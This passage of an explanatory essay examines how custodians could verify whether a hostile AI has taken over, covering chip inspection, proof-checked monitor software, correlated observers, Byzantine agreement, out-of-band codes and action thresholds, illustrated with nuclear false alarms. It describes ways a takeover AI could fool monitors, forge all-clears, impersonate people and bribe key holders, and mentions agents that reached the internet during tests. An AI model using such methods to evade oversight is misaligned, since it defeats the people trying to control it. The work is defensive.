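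So what an examination shows depends heavily on who might have tampered with the chip. Suppose the custodians think a 28-nanometre chip is 10% likely to contain one malicious change. Puschner and colleagues found seven in ten changes on a chip of this kind. If the examiners find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 for a careless attacker, and the probability falls to about 3%. For an attacker who knows which cells look alike, the ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 10%.

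Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid the lookalike cells, and they expect that doing so would cost little. This would help with new monitors but not with chips already in use. More elaborate microscopy might tell apart the cells in some of the pairs, but it would be expensive.

Both studies also assume that the design file is clean. If an AI at the design company added a backdoor to the file, a chip made from that file would still match it. Hardening a design in advance is difficult too. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts against three attackers, and even the most optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

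### Screening by power draw

Electron microscopy is too slow to use on every device the custodians might want. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, from January 2026, proposes a faster test that leaves the device intact. A neural network learns the power draw of a clean microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) while the chip encrypts data, then flags devices whose power draw looks different. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 93.2% of 2,000 power recordings from a microcontroller running software with four malicious features.

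The researchers then tested each feature separately. The network flagged nearly every recording when the software contained a delay or a hidden trigger, but only 53% when the software corrupted one bit of the output. It flagged none when the software contained a secret command, because the test never ran that command. Real malicious features would probably also stay idle during a test.

All the recordings came from one microcontroller in one session, and the tampering was in its software, so the study does not show that the method can find altered circuits. Some results are also strange. The hidden trigger should run extra code only when the input starts with one particular byte out of 256, yet the network flagged all 1,000 recordings. The published score for the secret command implies that every recording of it looked more normal than every clean recording, whereas guessing would have given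 a mixture. The network may have partly learned differences between batches of recordings that were unrelated to tampering.

The method also needs a test bench that the intruder cannot reach and a baseline from devices already known to be clean. It cannot end the regress, but it could help the custodians decide which extra copies to dismantle.

### Hardware that changes after the check

Huang's most important objection, which applies even to a perfect examination, is that hardware has no equivalent of the published hash that lets people check a program just before running it. An expert can inspect a chip at the factory, but couriers, customs officers and warehouse staff handle it afterwards. Somebody could even buy a device, tamper with it and return it to the shop for the next customer. The lack of a hardware hash also weakens the software check, because a tampered processor can report the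 right hash for the wrong program.

*Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem* (Huang, 2020) borrows the name of a familiar software flaw, "time of check versus time of use", for the problem of trusting hardware. A batch of Huang's own circuit boards illustrates the gap between check and use. It left the factory on 26 June and was still going through customs on 2 July, according to *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!* (Huang, 2026).

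Huang's solution, described in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), is to let owners inspect the chip where they use it. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a digital camera without its usual infrared-blocking filter can photograph a chip's circuits through the back of the chip. This works even after the chip is soldered into a product, provided that the packaging leaves the back exposed. The photographs show blocks of memory and other large structures but not individual logic cells.

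Huang therefore combines the photograph with a self-test. A Trojan could fake the right answers only with extra circuits, and if the test is demanding enough, those circuits should be large enough to show up in the photograph. This is a good way to make two weak checks support each other, though Huang has only roughly estimated how demanding the test must be. Neither infrared light nor an ordinary electron microscope would reveal a Trojan that changes only the chemical treatment of some transistors.

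Huang has since helped design a chip for this kind of inspection, the Baochip-1x. According to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, most of its computing logic is open for anyone to read, and its packaging lets owners photograph the circuits. Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) estimates that inspection reduces the amount of memory somebody could hide, to respond only to a secret sequence of commands, from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes. That is still enough for a copy of a secret key, although the attacker would also have to hide the circuits that use it.

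The photograph appears on a screen, so an intruder in the camera or the computer could substitute a picture of a clean chip. The custodians could use equipment that has never been on a network and photograph a few different chips as a positive control. An intruder would then have to recognise each chip and have a convincing picture of it ready.

### Proving that the software is correct

A monitor also runs software. Testing covers only some of the inputs it might receive, but *formal verification* can cover them all. Somebody writes a precise requirement and a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and a separate program, the proof checker, checks each step. A sound checker rejects any false proof, so the custodians could use a proof even if a suspect AI wrote it.

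Until recently, such proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. AI models can now also write machine-checked proofs, which should reduce the work for experts. A simple monitor also needs little software, so verifying a program as short as Kütt and Glaser's looks feasible.

Each proof covers only what its requirement states. For example, a proof might show that no input up to a certain size can make a program crash with a memory error. It would not cover larger inputs or other kinds of error. A login program that accepts a secret second password could still meet this requirement, since accepting the password need not cause a memory error.

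A badly stated requirement can make a proof useless. Suppose the custodians require that "every alarm the monitor sends carries a valid signature". A monitor that never sends an alarm meets this requirement. They should also require the monitor to send an alarm whenever a reading differs from the baseline or readings stop arriving. Even then, the proof would not show whether the baseline was clean. If an AI writes the requirements as well as the proofs, people have to read the requirements closely.

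The proof also relies on a mathematical description of the processor. Dorschel and colleagues' altered Ibex would not behave as described, so a proof about a program would no longer hold when the program ran on that chip. If the proof is about source code, the compiler must also translate that code correctly. The proof checker runs on a computer too, but it is one of the easier parts to secure. Some checkers are only a few hundred lines long, so the custodians could have several people write their own and run them on unrelated machines, including old ones.

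### What is left to trust

Suppose the custodians combine the best of these methods. They obtain ten copies of a simple monitor with an old, well-understood processor and no radio. They roll dice to choose one, then dismantle five of the others and examine their chips. They install software whose proof of correctness they have checked, calibrate the monitor against physical references, and lock it in a sealed cabinet beside the machine it monitors.

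To see how much doubt remains, they should assume that a takeover has happened and ask how the AI could have corrupted the monitor. Say there is a 5% chance that it tampered with some of the copies before the selection. The best it could then hope for is a 10% chance of success, which contributes 0.5%. Add a 1% chance that all ten copies share a flaw that the examiners cannot recognise, and a 2% chance that somebody reached the chosen copy afterwards. The total is about 3.5%. (These figures are invented.)

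A corrupted monitor would show "all clear" during a takeover, so an all-clear has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.035. An all-clear can therefore reduce a 1% probability of a takeover to about 0.035%, but no further, even if the monitor repeats it every hour for a year. Better guards and seals would lower that limit more than dismantling more copies, which would hardly change it because most of the remaining doubt concerns the shared flaw and what happened after the selection.

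The custodians would still have to trust the people who dated the parts, examined the chips, wrote the requirements and watched the cabinet. Baker and colleagues treat interviews and whistleblower programmes as separate layers of verification, partly because they need no new technology. They matter here because an AI that cannot reach a locked cabinet over a network may still be able to bribe, threaten or deceive someone with a key. If the cabinet needs two keys held by different people, the AI has to succeed with both people.

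## How many observers must agree, and how independent must they be?

If one key holder or monitor is too easy to corrupt, the custodians could set up several *observers* and act only when enough of them agree. An observer is a person or instrument that gives a verdict on whether a takeover has happened. The value of their agreement depends mainly on what the observers have in common.

### Three alarms

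One alarm from the custodians' probe has a likelihood ratio of 16 (80% detection against 5% false alarms) and raises a 1% probability of a takeover to about 14%. Suppose the custodians have three such probes and all three raise an alarm. If the probes make their mistakes independently, the ratios multiply:

16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096

The odds rise from 1:99 to 4,096:99, which is a probability of about 98%.

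But the probes may share a *common cause*, one fault or one intruder that makes several apparently separate observers wrong together. It could be a bad software update, a power surge, or somebody forging signals on a cable that all three use. Say that this sets off all three probes 2% of the time, whether or not there is a takeover, and that they are independent otherwise. The probability of three alarms is then:

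- with a takeover: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.522
- without a takeover: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0201

The likelihood ratio is about 26, and the same three alarms now raise the probability only to about 21%.

Better probes would not help much. Even if the common cause were their only source of error, three alarms would raise the probability of compromise only to about 34%. Making the common cause rarer helps more. With the original probes, three alarms give a probability of 50% if the common cause occurs once in 200 checks, and 90% if it occurs about once in 2,200.

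The custodians also have to decide how many alarms to require. The table compares four rules.

| Alarms required | Takeovers detected by independent probes | Probability of a takeover, independent probes | Probability of a takeover, 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 | 90% | 56% | 25% |
| 3 of 3 | 51% | 98% | 21% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 94% | 89% | 31% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 99.99% | 15% |

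Requiring all five probes to agree misses many takeovers, because each probe misses one in five. It also lets an intruder prevent the alarm by silencing one probe. If there is a common cause of false alarms, five alarms out of five are weaker evidence of a takeover than three out of five, because the common cause always sets off all five and a real takeover usually doesn't.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated the same effect for police line-ups. They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt start out even, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. Each additional witness who agrees lowers it, and after ten it is below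 60%. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if every judge found him guilty.

When every probe raises an alarm at once, the custodians should look for a shared fault. A little disagreement among the probes doesn't show that the alarms are real, because an intruder forging them could leave one or two probes quiet.

A lack of alarms has the same weakness. If three independent probes raise no alarm, the probability of a takeover falls from 1% to about 0.01%. If an AI that had taken over would have a 50% chance of controlling all three, the probability falls only to about 0.6%.

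### Programs that failed together

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and goes with the majority. Engineers once hoped that versions written this way would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed.

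But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed. Two programs from different universities failed 2,297 and 936 times. They failed together on 325 tests, compared with about two expected if their failures had been independent.

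The students had made similar mistakes without copying. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. Several forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested one small problem, and that extra versions might still improve reliability. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment by giving the original specification to AI coding agents that used 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. At least two failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Majority voting among three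 programs still improved reliability, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios did not fail on any input.

Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code finds that at least two programs in the same language failed on 426 inputs for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust. Only 429 inputs caused shared failures in all, so at least 416 of them must have made two or more programs fail in each language.

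The two teams disagree about what caused the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not think any came from flaws in their specification, but Ron and colleagues trace most of theirs to hard or ambiguous parts of the same specification. If Ron and colleagues are right, observers who work from the same instructions may all misread them in the same way, even if they never meet.

Testing can't easily establish that observers are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no practical experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently. The custodians face a milder version of this problem. To be 95% confident that a common cause produces a shared false alarm less than once in 2,200 checks, they would need about 6,700 checks without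 one, or nine months of hourly testing. Even then, they would have tested only for accidents, because an intruder can wait until the testing is over.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Some of the observers may be AI models, since people cannot read millions of log entries. These models may not be independent of each other, even if they come from rival companies.

In May 2026 Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors went together and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent votes:

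effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine models count as about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and about 29 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong on roughly one unanimous answer in 10,000.

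Other tests also found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

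Kohli's models date from 2025 or earlier, and people also disagree on some of the test questions. But newer models may be no more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. These errors were also unintentional. If the hostile AI is a modified version of a model on the panel, that model might deliberately help it, or might simply judge its behaviour normal. The custodians can use AI models to search logs, but they should count a whole panel as one or two observers and have people check some of the results.

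### Is a second instrument always better?

Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that alarms from two different instruments are not always stronger evidence than two alarms from one. Their result contradicts the intuitive view that more varied evidence gives stronger support, which philosophers call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*.

Each of their instruments is either perfect or useless, and the user doesn't know which. A useless instrument answers at random. In one of their examples, translated into the custodians' terms, a probe has a 20% chance of being perfect, and a useless one raises an alarm 20% of the time. The probe looks for a sign that is present in 90% of takeovers and in 10% of cases without one. If the custodians start with a 50% probability of a takeover, two alarms from the same probe raise it to 80%, but one alarm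 from each of two such probes looking for the same sign raises it to 77%.

A useless probe would rarely raise two alarms in a row, so a second alarm makes it more likely that the probe works, which also makes the first alarm more believable. A second alarm from a separate probe provides less support for the first.

This exception is narrow when both instruments look for the same sign. If r is the chance that an instrument is perfect and a is the chance that a useless one raises an alarm, a single instrument is better than two only when (1 − a)(1 − r) is more than 1/2. That can't happen if r is at least 1/2.

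The exception also depends on how an instrument fails. In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), François Claveau replaced the random instrument with a biased one that always gives the same answer. In the example above, a second alarm from the same probe then leaves the probability unchanged at 65%, while alarms from two probes still raise it to 77%. Claveau found that fully independent instruments always provide stronger evidence than fully dependent ones in such comparisons, although a little more independence can sometimes weaken the evidence if the instruments are very unreliable.

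Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found a different exception that can occur even with fairly reliable instruments. For example, suppose a probe with a 75% chance of being sound checks for two signs of a takeover, each of which appears in only a third of takeovers and almost never otherwise. If the probe reports the first sign, the probability of a takeover rises from 50% to 79%. If it then reports the second sign, the probability falls to 67%, because a probe that always reports trouble is now a more likely explanation than two rare signs appearing together. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

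*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2021) presents a later, more realistic model in which good instruments sometimes make mistakes and biased ones are not biased every time. The thesis still has exceptions in this model, but fewer, and it holds in most realistic cases.

Claveau's assumption fits a hostile AI better than Bovens and Hartmann's, because an intruder that controls a probe can make it return the same false reading every time. The custodians should therefore prefer a reading from a different kind of instrument to a second reading from the same one. They should also be wary if several unlikely readings come from one instrument.

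### When some of the observers are lying

An intruder may also control some of the observers, which can then give different false reports to different people. Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In their example, several generals, some of them traitors, surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals need a procedure that leads them all to attack or all to retreat, and if a loyal general sends an order, every other loyal general must follow it.

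With three participants, a single traitor can make agreement impossible. Suppose an archive has copies in three vaults, North, East and West, and the custodians want to open all of them or none. North sends the order "open" to the other two. West then tells East that North's order was "stay shut". East can't tell whether West is lying or North sent two different orders. East has to obey North, because North may be loyal. West has to obey North for the same reason, so if North is the traitor and sends them different orders, one vault opens and the other stays shut.

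A fourth vault, South, solves the problem. North sends its order to the other three, each passes what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of its three versions. If West lies about a loyal North's order, East still has two true versions and one false one. If North is the traitor, the other three are loyal and hold the same three versions, so they all reach the same decision.

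Lamport and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Coping with m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 participants, so two traitors require seven. Fawzi and colleagues found a looser limit for sensors, where false ones must always be fewer than half. Their sensors report to one place, so a false sensor can't show different readings to different people.

Unforgeable signatures remove the limit, so the loyal participants can agree no matter how many traitors there are. If North signs two contradictory orders, East and West can compare them and see that North is the traitor. West can't invent an order from North, because it can't forge North's signature. The loyal participants don't all need direct lines to each other, as long as loyal participants can relay their messages. But an intruder that steals a custodian's signing key can sign as that custodian, so the custodian counts as a traitor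 even if they are honest.

Even so, the agreed answer can be false. Lamport and colleagues point out that their procedures only guarantee that every working computer uses the same input. In a missile defence system, input from a faulty radar would lead all the computers to agree on the wrong answer, so the system needs several radars as well as several computers. Similarly, four honest custodians who read the same forged status page will all conclude that nothing is wrong.

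### Choosing observers

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers deliberately keep backups independent by looking for faults that could disable several parts at once and changing the design to remove them. The custodians can do the same on paper by listing everything each observer's verdict depends on, including power, clocks, software, suppliers, instructions and the people who maintain it. Anything that appears on two lists is a possible common cause of failure.

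Observers should differ in where they are, who supplied their equipment, what physical quantity they measure and who operates them. One might read mechanical gauges at a waterworks, another might measure the current drawn by servers in a different city, and a third might examine disks with a clean operating system. An AI would need three different methods to fool all three. If it had an independent 10% chance of fooling each one, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling them all. Three identical current probes might share a flaw that gave the AI a 10% chance of fooling all three at once.

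The people should not all have the same employer or belong to the same group chat. It also helps if a different person writes each observer's instructions, since an ambiguous sentence can mislead everyone who reads it.

Even well-chosen observers lose their independence if they hear one another's opinions before forming their own. Suppose the first of three observers announces an alarm and the other two go along with it. The three alarms are then no stronger evidence than one, and the probability of a takeover rises to 14%, instead of the 98% it would reach if the alarms were independent. If the other two each have a 50% chance of going along and otherwise judge for themselves, it rises to about 32%.

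AI observers that share a source can also agree on something false. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents that read the same stream of reports accepted a false rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge that could see the original material. The paper suggests recording which pieces of evidence support each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself.

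Each human observer can do this on paper by writing down the reading, the time, the verdict and everything they relied on, then sealing the sheet before learning what anyone else found. Observers may change their minds after the sheets are opened, but the custodians should count the sealed verdicts.

### Reporting without the suspect network

The observers then have to compare verdicts without giving the intruder a chance to change them. AI can now imitate a person's voice and face well enough to take part in a live call. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues were all faked. When several familiar people agree on a call, a single forger may therefore be faking all of them. Asking personal questions is a weak test if the forger has read everyone's email.

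**Meetings in person** give the best protection. Fake voices and video can't stand in for people in the room, and people who already know each other are hard to impersonate. Everyone also hears the same statement at the same time, so a traitor can't tell different custodians different things. The custodians therefore no longer need more than three times as many participants as traitors, although they still need an honest majority to reach the right verdict. The invitation is the weak point, because a faked call could postpone or move the meeting. The custodians should fix the times and places in advance and ignore any later change that does not arrive in person.

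Couriers can carry the sealed sheets when the observers are too far apart to meet. An AI can't alter a sheet of paper over a network, but it can phone the courier, imitate a custodian's voice and ask for the envelope to be taken elsewhere. Couriers should take no instructions by phone, and recipients should know them by sight. Sending two couriers by different routes protects against one being delayed or bribed.

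**Pre-shared codes** let people use a channel they don't trust. Two custodians can roll dice to generate two random numbers for each date, one meaning "takeover" and the other "no takeover", and each keep a handwritten copy of the list. An intruder has a one-in-100,000 chance of guessing a five-digit number. The number has to stand for the verdict. If it only proved the caller's identity, an AI intercepting the call could let the real custodian give the number and then imitate their voice for the rest of the conversation. The lists must stay away from cameras, copiers and computers.

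A shared list doesn't work as a signature, because both people know all the numbers. East could make up a report from North and show it to West with the right code. In 1979 Lamport described a signature that prevents this and can be sent by voice. North chooses two long secret numbers, one for each verdict, and gives everyone the hash of each on paper. To report a takeover, North reads out the number for that verdict. Anyone can compute its hash and check it against the paper, but nobody else can work out the other number. If both numbers appear, everyone knows that North is dishonest or has lost control of the secrets. Each pair of numbers works for only one report. The custodians also need a hash function that the AI can't break and a clean, disconnected computer to check the hashes.

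**Radio** is faster than a courier and can bypass the telephone network. Handheld sets usually reach a few kilometres, while shortwave signals can travel thousands by bouncing off the upper atmosphere. But many modern radio systems pass calls through internet-connected relays, so the custodians would need simple sets that communicate directly with each other. Static makes a cloned voice especially hard to recognise, so they should rely on the code instead. An intruder with a transmitter can also jam the signal. Amateur radio rules generally forbid messages coded to hide their meaning, so the custodians should arrange a suitable licence beforehand.

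Codes can't stop an intruder from blocking a message. Lamport and colleagues note that a failed line looks the same as a failed participant, so without signatures each blocked line counts against the number of traitors the group can tolerate. The observers should report on a fixed schedule even when they have nothing to report. If a courier takes at most six hours and the observers' watches differ by at most five minutes, a recipient knows six hours and five minutes after the scheduled time that a report is missing. The custodians also have to decide in advance what a missing report means. An intruder who jams the radio can open the archive if silence counts as a vote to open it, or keep it shut if silence counts as a vote against, so the decision depends on which mistake would do more harm.

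### What isolation costs

Reaching agreement takes time. Lamport and colleagues report that any procedure that copes with m traitors may need m + 1 rounds of messages, with or without signatures. With two traitors and couriers who take six hours per round, the observers might need three rounds, or 18 hours, to agree. By comparison, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet within about a day of their tests resuming. Meeting in person takes only one round, but everyone has to travel there first.

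Isolated observers also can't ask anyone about an odd reading. A technician who finds a changed system file can't phone the manufacturer to ask whether last night's update explains it. If being able to ask cut the probe's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, an alarm would raise the probability of a takeover to 45% instead of 14%. Some clues mean nothing until two people compare them, like the storage account that linked OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

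The custodians can recover some of this help by storing manuals and records of updates and past false alarms on paper or on disconnected machines. They could also have the observers seal their verdicts before discussing them with specialists who have been using the ordinary network. The specialists may explain a strange reading, but an explanation that came over the network should not cancel an alarm until somebody has checked it another way.

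## When is the evidence strong enough to act on?

Suppose the observers compare their sealed sheets and estimate a 21% probability of a takeover, the figure based on three alarms that may share a cause. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on what the custodians plan to do next, because mistakenly unplugging an office does far less harm than mistakenly rebuilding a hospital's computers.

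### Deriving the threshold

The custodians can make two kinds of mistake. They can take a step when there is no takeover, which is a false alarm, or fail to take it when there is one, which is a miss. Let p be the probability of a takeover, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. The expected cost of each choice is:

- acting: (1 − p) × F
- not acting: p × M

Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × M gives:

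p / (1 − p) > F / M

The custodians should act when the odds of a takeover exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from missing a real one.

A probability of 21% means odds of 21 to 79, or about 0.27. That may be enough for a minor, reversible step, such as disconnecting the archive's offices from the internet for a few days. If a miss would be 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is odds of 1/50, a probability of about 2%, and 21% is well above it. Rebuilding a country's hospitals from the archive can't be undone. If a false alarm there would be 10 times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is odds of 10, a probability of about 91%, and 21% is far too low.

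Missing a takeover could do less harm than a false alarm, because M includes only the harm that the custodians would prevent by taking this step now. If they wait, they can often still rebuild the hospitals next week.

The custodians don't need to estimate harms precisely. At a 21% probability of compromise, they only have to decide whether a miss would be more or less than about four times as harmful as a false alarm (79/21 ≈ 3.8). Bayes' rule also shows how strong the evidence must be to trigger each step. Starting from a 1% probability, the minor step requires a likelihood ratio of about 2 and the irreversible one requires 990.

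Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler threshold, under which infrastructure should be shut down when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the shutdown would do. This ignores how confident people are that the takeover is real. If a shutdown does harm F whether or not the takeover is real, and would prevent harm D if it is, then M is D − F and the rule becomes p > F/D. A shutdown that would prevent ten times as much harm as it causes is therefore worthwhile at any probability above 10%, but one that would prevent only as much harm as it causes is not worthwhile even if the takeover is certain. A threshold based on damage also gives no reason to act against a takeover that is still hidden.

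### Whether to wait for another reading

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed *sequential testing*, a method for deciding when to stop testing. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios together as results arrive, and stops when the product rises above an upper limit or falls below a lower one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent observations and two competing explanations, no test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average.

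With the custodians' original probe, an alarm multiplies the odds of a takeover by 16 and a quiet check multiplies them by 20/95. The custodians start with a 1% probability of a takeover, and agree to act if it reaches 91% and stand down if it falls below 0.1%. They therefore act if the first three checks all raise alarms and stand down if the first two are quiet, while mixed results prolong the test. If the checks are independent, the test takes an average of 4.2 checks when there is a takeover and 2.3 when there isn't. The custodians miss about 4% of takeovers and act wrongly about once in 5,000 tests. A fixed-length test with similar error rates would need seven checks.

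The 1% applies to a single test prompted by an event such as the caller's warning. If the custodians checked every hour and began a new test whenever the last one ended, they would run about 3,700 tests a year and open the archive by mistake about three times every four years. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much higher upper limit.

More checks also can't overcome a lasting common cause. If the 2% common cause behind the 21% figure affected every check, no number of alarms would raise the probability above 34%. Custodians waiting for 91% would need a different kind of evidence to reach it.

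Meanwhile the intruder may be spreading. If it doubled the number of machines it controlled every six hours, it would have 1.6 times as many after 4.2 hourly checks, 2.2 times as many after seven, and eight times as many after the 18 hours that three rounds of couriers could take.

A reading is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. With the probability of compromise at 21%, a check by a separate probe that raised no alarm would lower it to about 5%, which is still above the 2% threshold for disconnecting the offices. The custodians should therefore disconnect first and check afterwards. One more independent alarm would raise the probability to 81%, and a second would raise it to more than 98%, so it makes sense to wait for both before taking the irreversible step, unless the delay would do more harm than a wrong decision.

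### False alarms in nuclear warning

Nuclear warning is the best-documented case of people deciding whether to act on signals that might be false. In the American system, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, NORAD, sent warnings to other command posts. One of these belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers.

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes operators seeing the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. The satellites and radars had detected no missiles, and commanders called off the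 alert.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the next false alarms. As Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, recount, SAC's screens showed two missiles approaching early on 3 June 1980, and more 18 seconds later. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The duty officers soon concluded that the warning was false, for three reasons:

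- The sensors had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
- Different command posts were seeing different numbers.

A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment caused the false warnings. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the warnings returned. A software fix installed after the first incident did not stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

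In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that Strategic Air Command took precautions such as starting bomber engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous. This fits the threshold rule, since starting engines does little harm and is reversible, while bombers caught on the ground are lost. A nuclear counterattack needs far stronger evidence.

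The command posts had three levels of conference, each with more senior people than the last. Hart and Goldwater's counts show that alarms rarely went from one level to the next.

| Conference | Who took part | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
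| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, counts five threat assessment conferences because it includes one on 6 June. None of these alarms came from an attack, although one came from real Soviet missiles launched in a training exercise.

American missile warning also relied on both satellites, which detected the heat of a rocket's engine, and ground radars, which tracked the missile itself. Something that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to also produce a matching radar track. After the June alarms, SAC told its duty officer that he should, under most conditions, compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

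The Soviet Union had a similar scare on 26 September 1983, when its new warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov later said he had never been completely sure the alarm was false.

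Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan also objected, arguing that officials might have launched bombers or worse if the same errors had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Bayes' rule supports his objection, because people who already expect an attack need less evidence to believe one is happening.

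### Accidents and deceptions

These errors were accidents, and two of the three clues that exposed the June alarms depended on that. The faulty chip inserted the digit 2 at random, so the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. A hostile AI could send every post the same convincing data about a false attack. The software of November 1979 had already produced a realistic simulated attack, as its designers intended.

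The remaining clue was that the sensors had detected nothing. The same check would expose a staged alarm unless the intruder also controlled the sensors or the lines that carried their data. The rule that two kinds of sensor must agree gives little protection if both report through one compromised network. The custodians should therefore have somebody read at least one instrument on site.

Petrov's reasoning would also be risky against a deceiver. An intruder that knew officers dismissed small or odd-looking attacks could make its real attack look that way. Hart and Goldwater raised the related question of whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An AI could send obvious nonsense, wait for technicians to blame a faulty chip, and then attack. If the custodians find an innocent explanation for one strange reading, they should discount that reading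 but still count the others as evidence.

A forged all-clear is harder to expose than a forged alarm. A Soviet missile attack would have been undeniable after about 30 minutes, when the missiles arrived, but a hidden takeover need not become obvious by any particular time. The custodians also lack the experience of false alarms that NORAD gained from thousands of conferences to assess warnings. They could gain some through unannounced drills that include both forged alarms and forged all-clears.

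### Missed check-ins

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a routine message so that they would notice if a line went dead. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s, which turned the routine message into the false alarm. NORAD then switched to a message that reported only the state of the line. The custodians' routine check-ins should likewise look nothing like their alarms.

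A missed check-in has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. Suppose an observer misses 2% of check-ins for ordinary reasons, such as illness or a flat tyre, and would miss 40% during a takeover. One missed check-in then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises a 1% probability of takeover to about 17%. If there is also a 10% chance that a lesser intruder is blocking check-ins when there is no takeover, the ratio falls to about 3.4 and the probability to about 3%.

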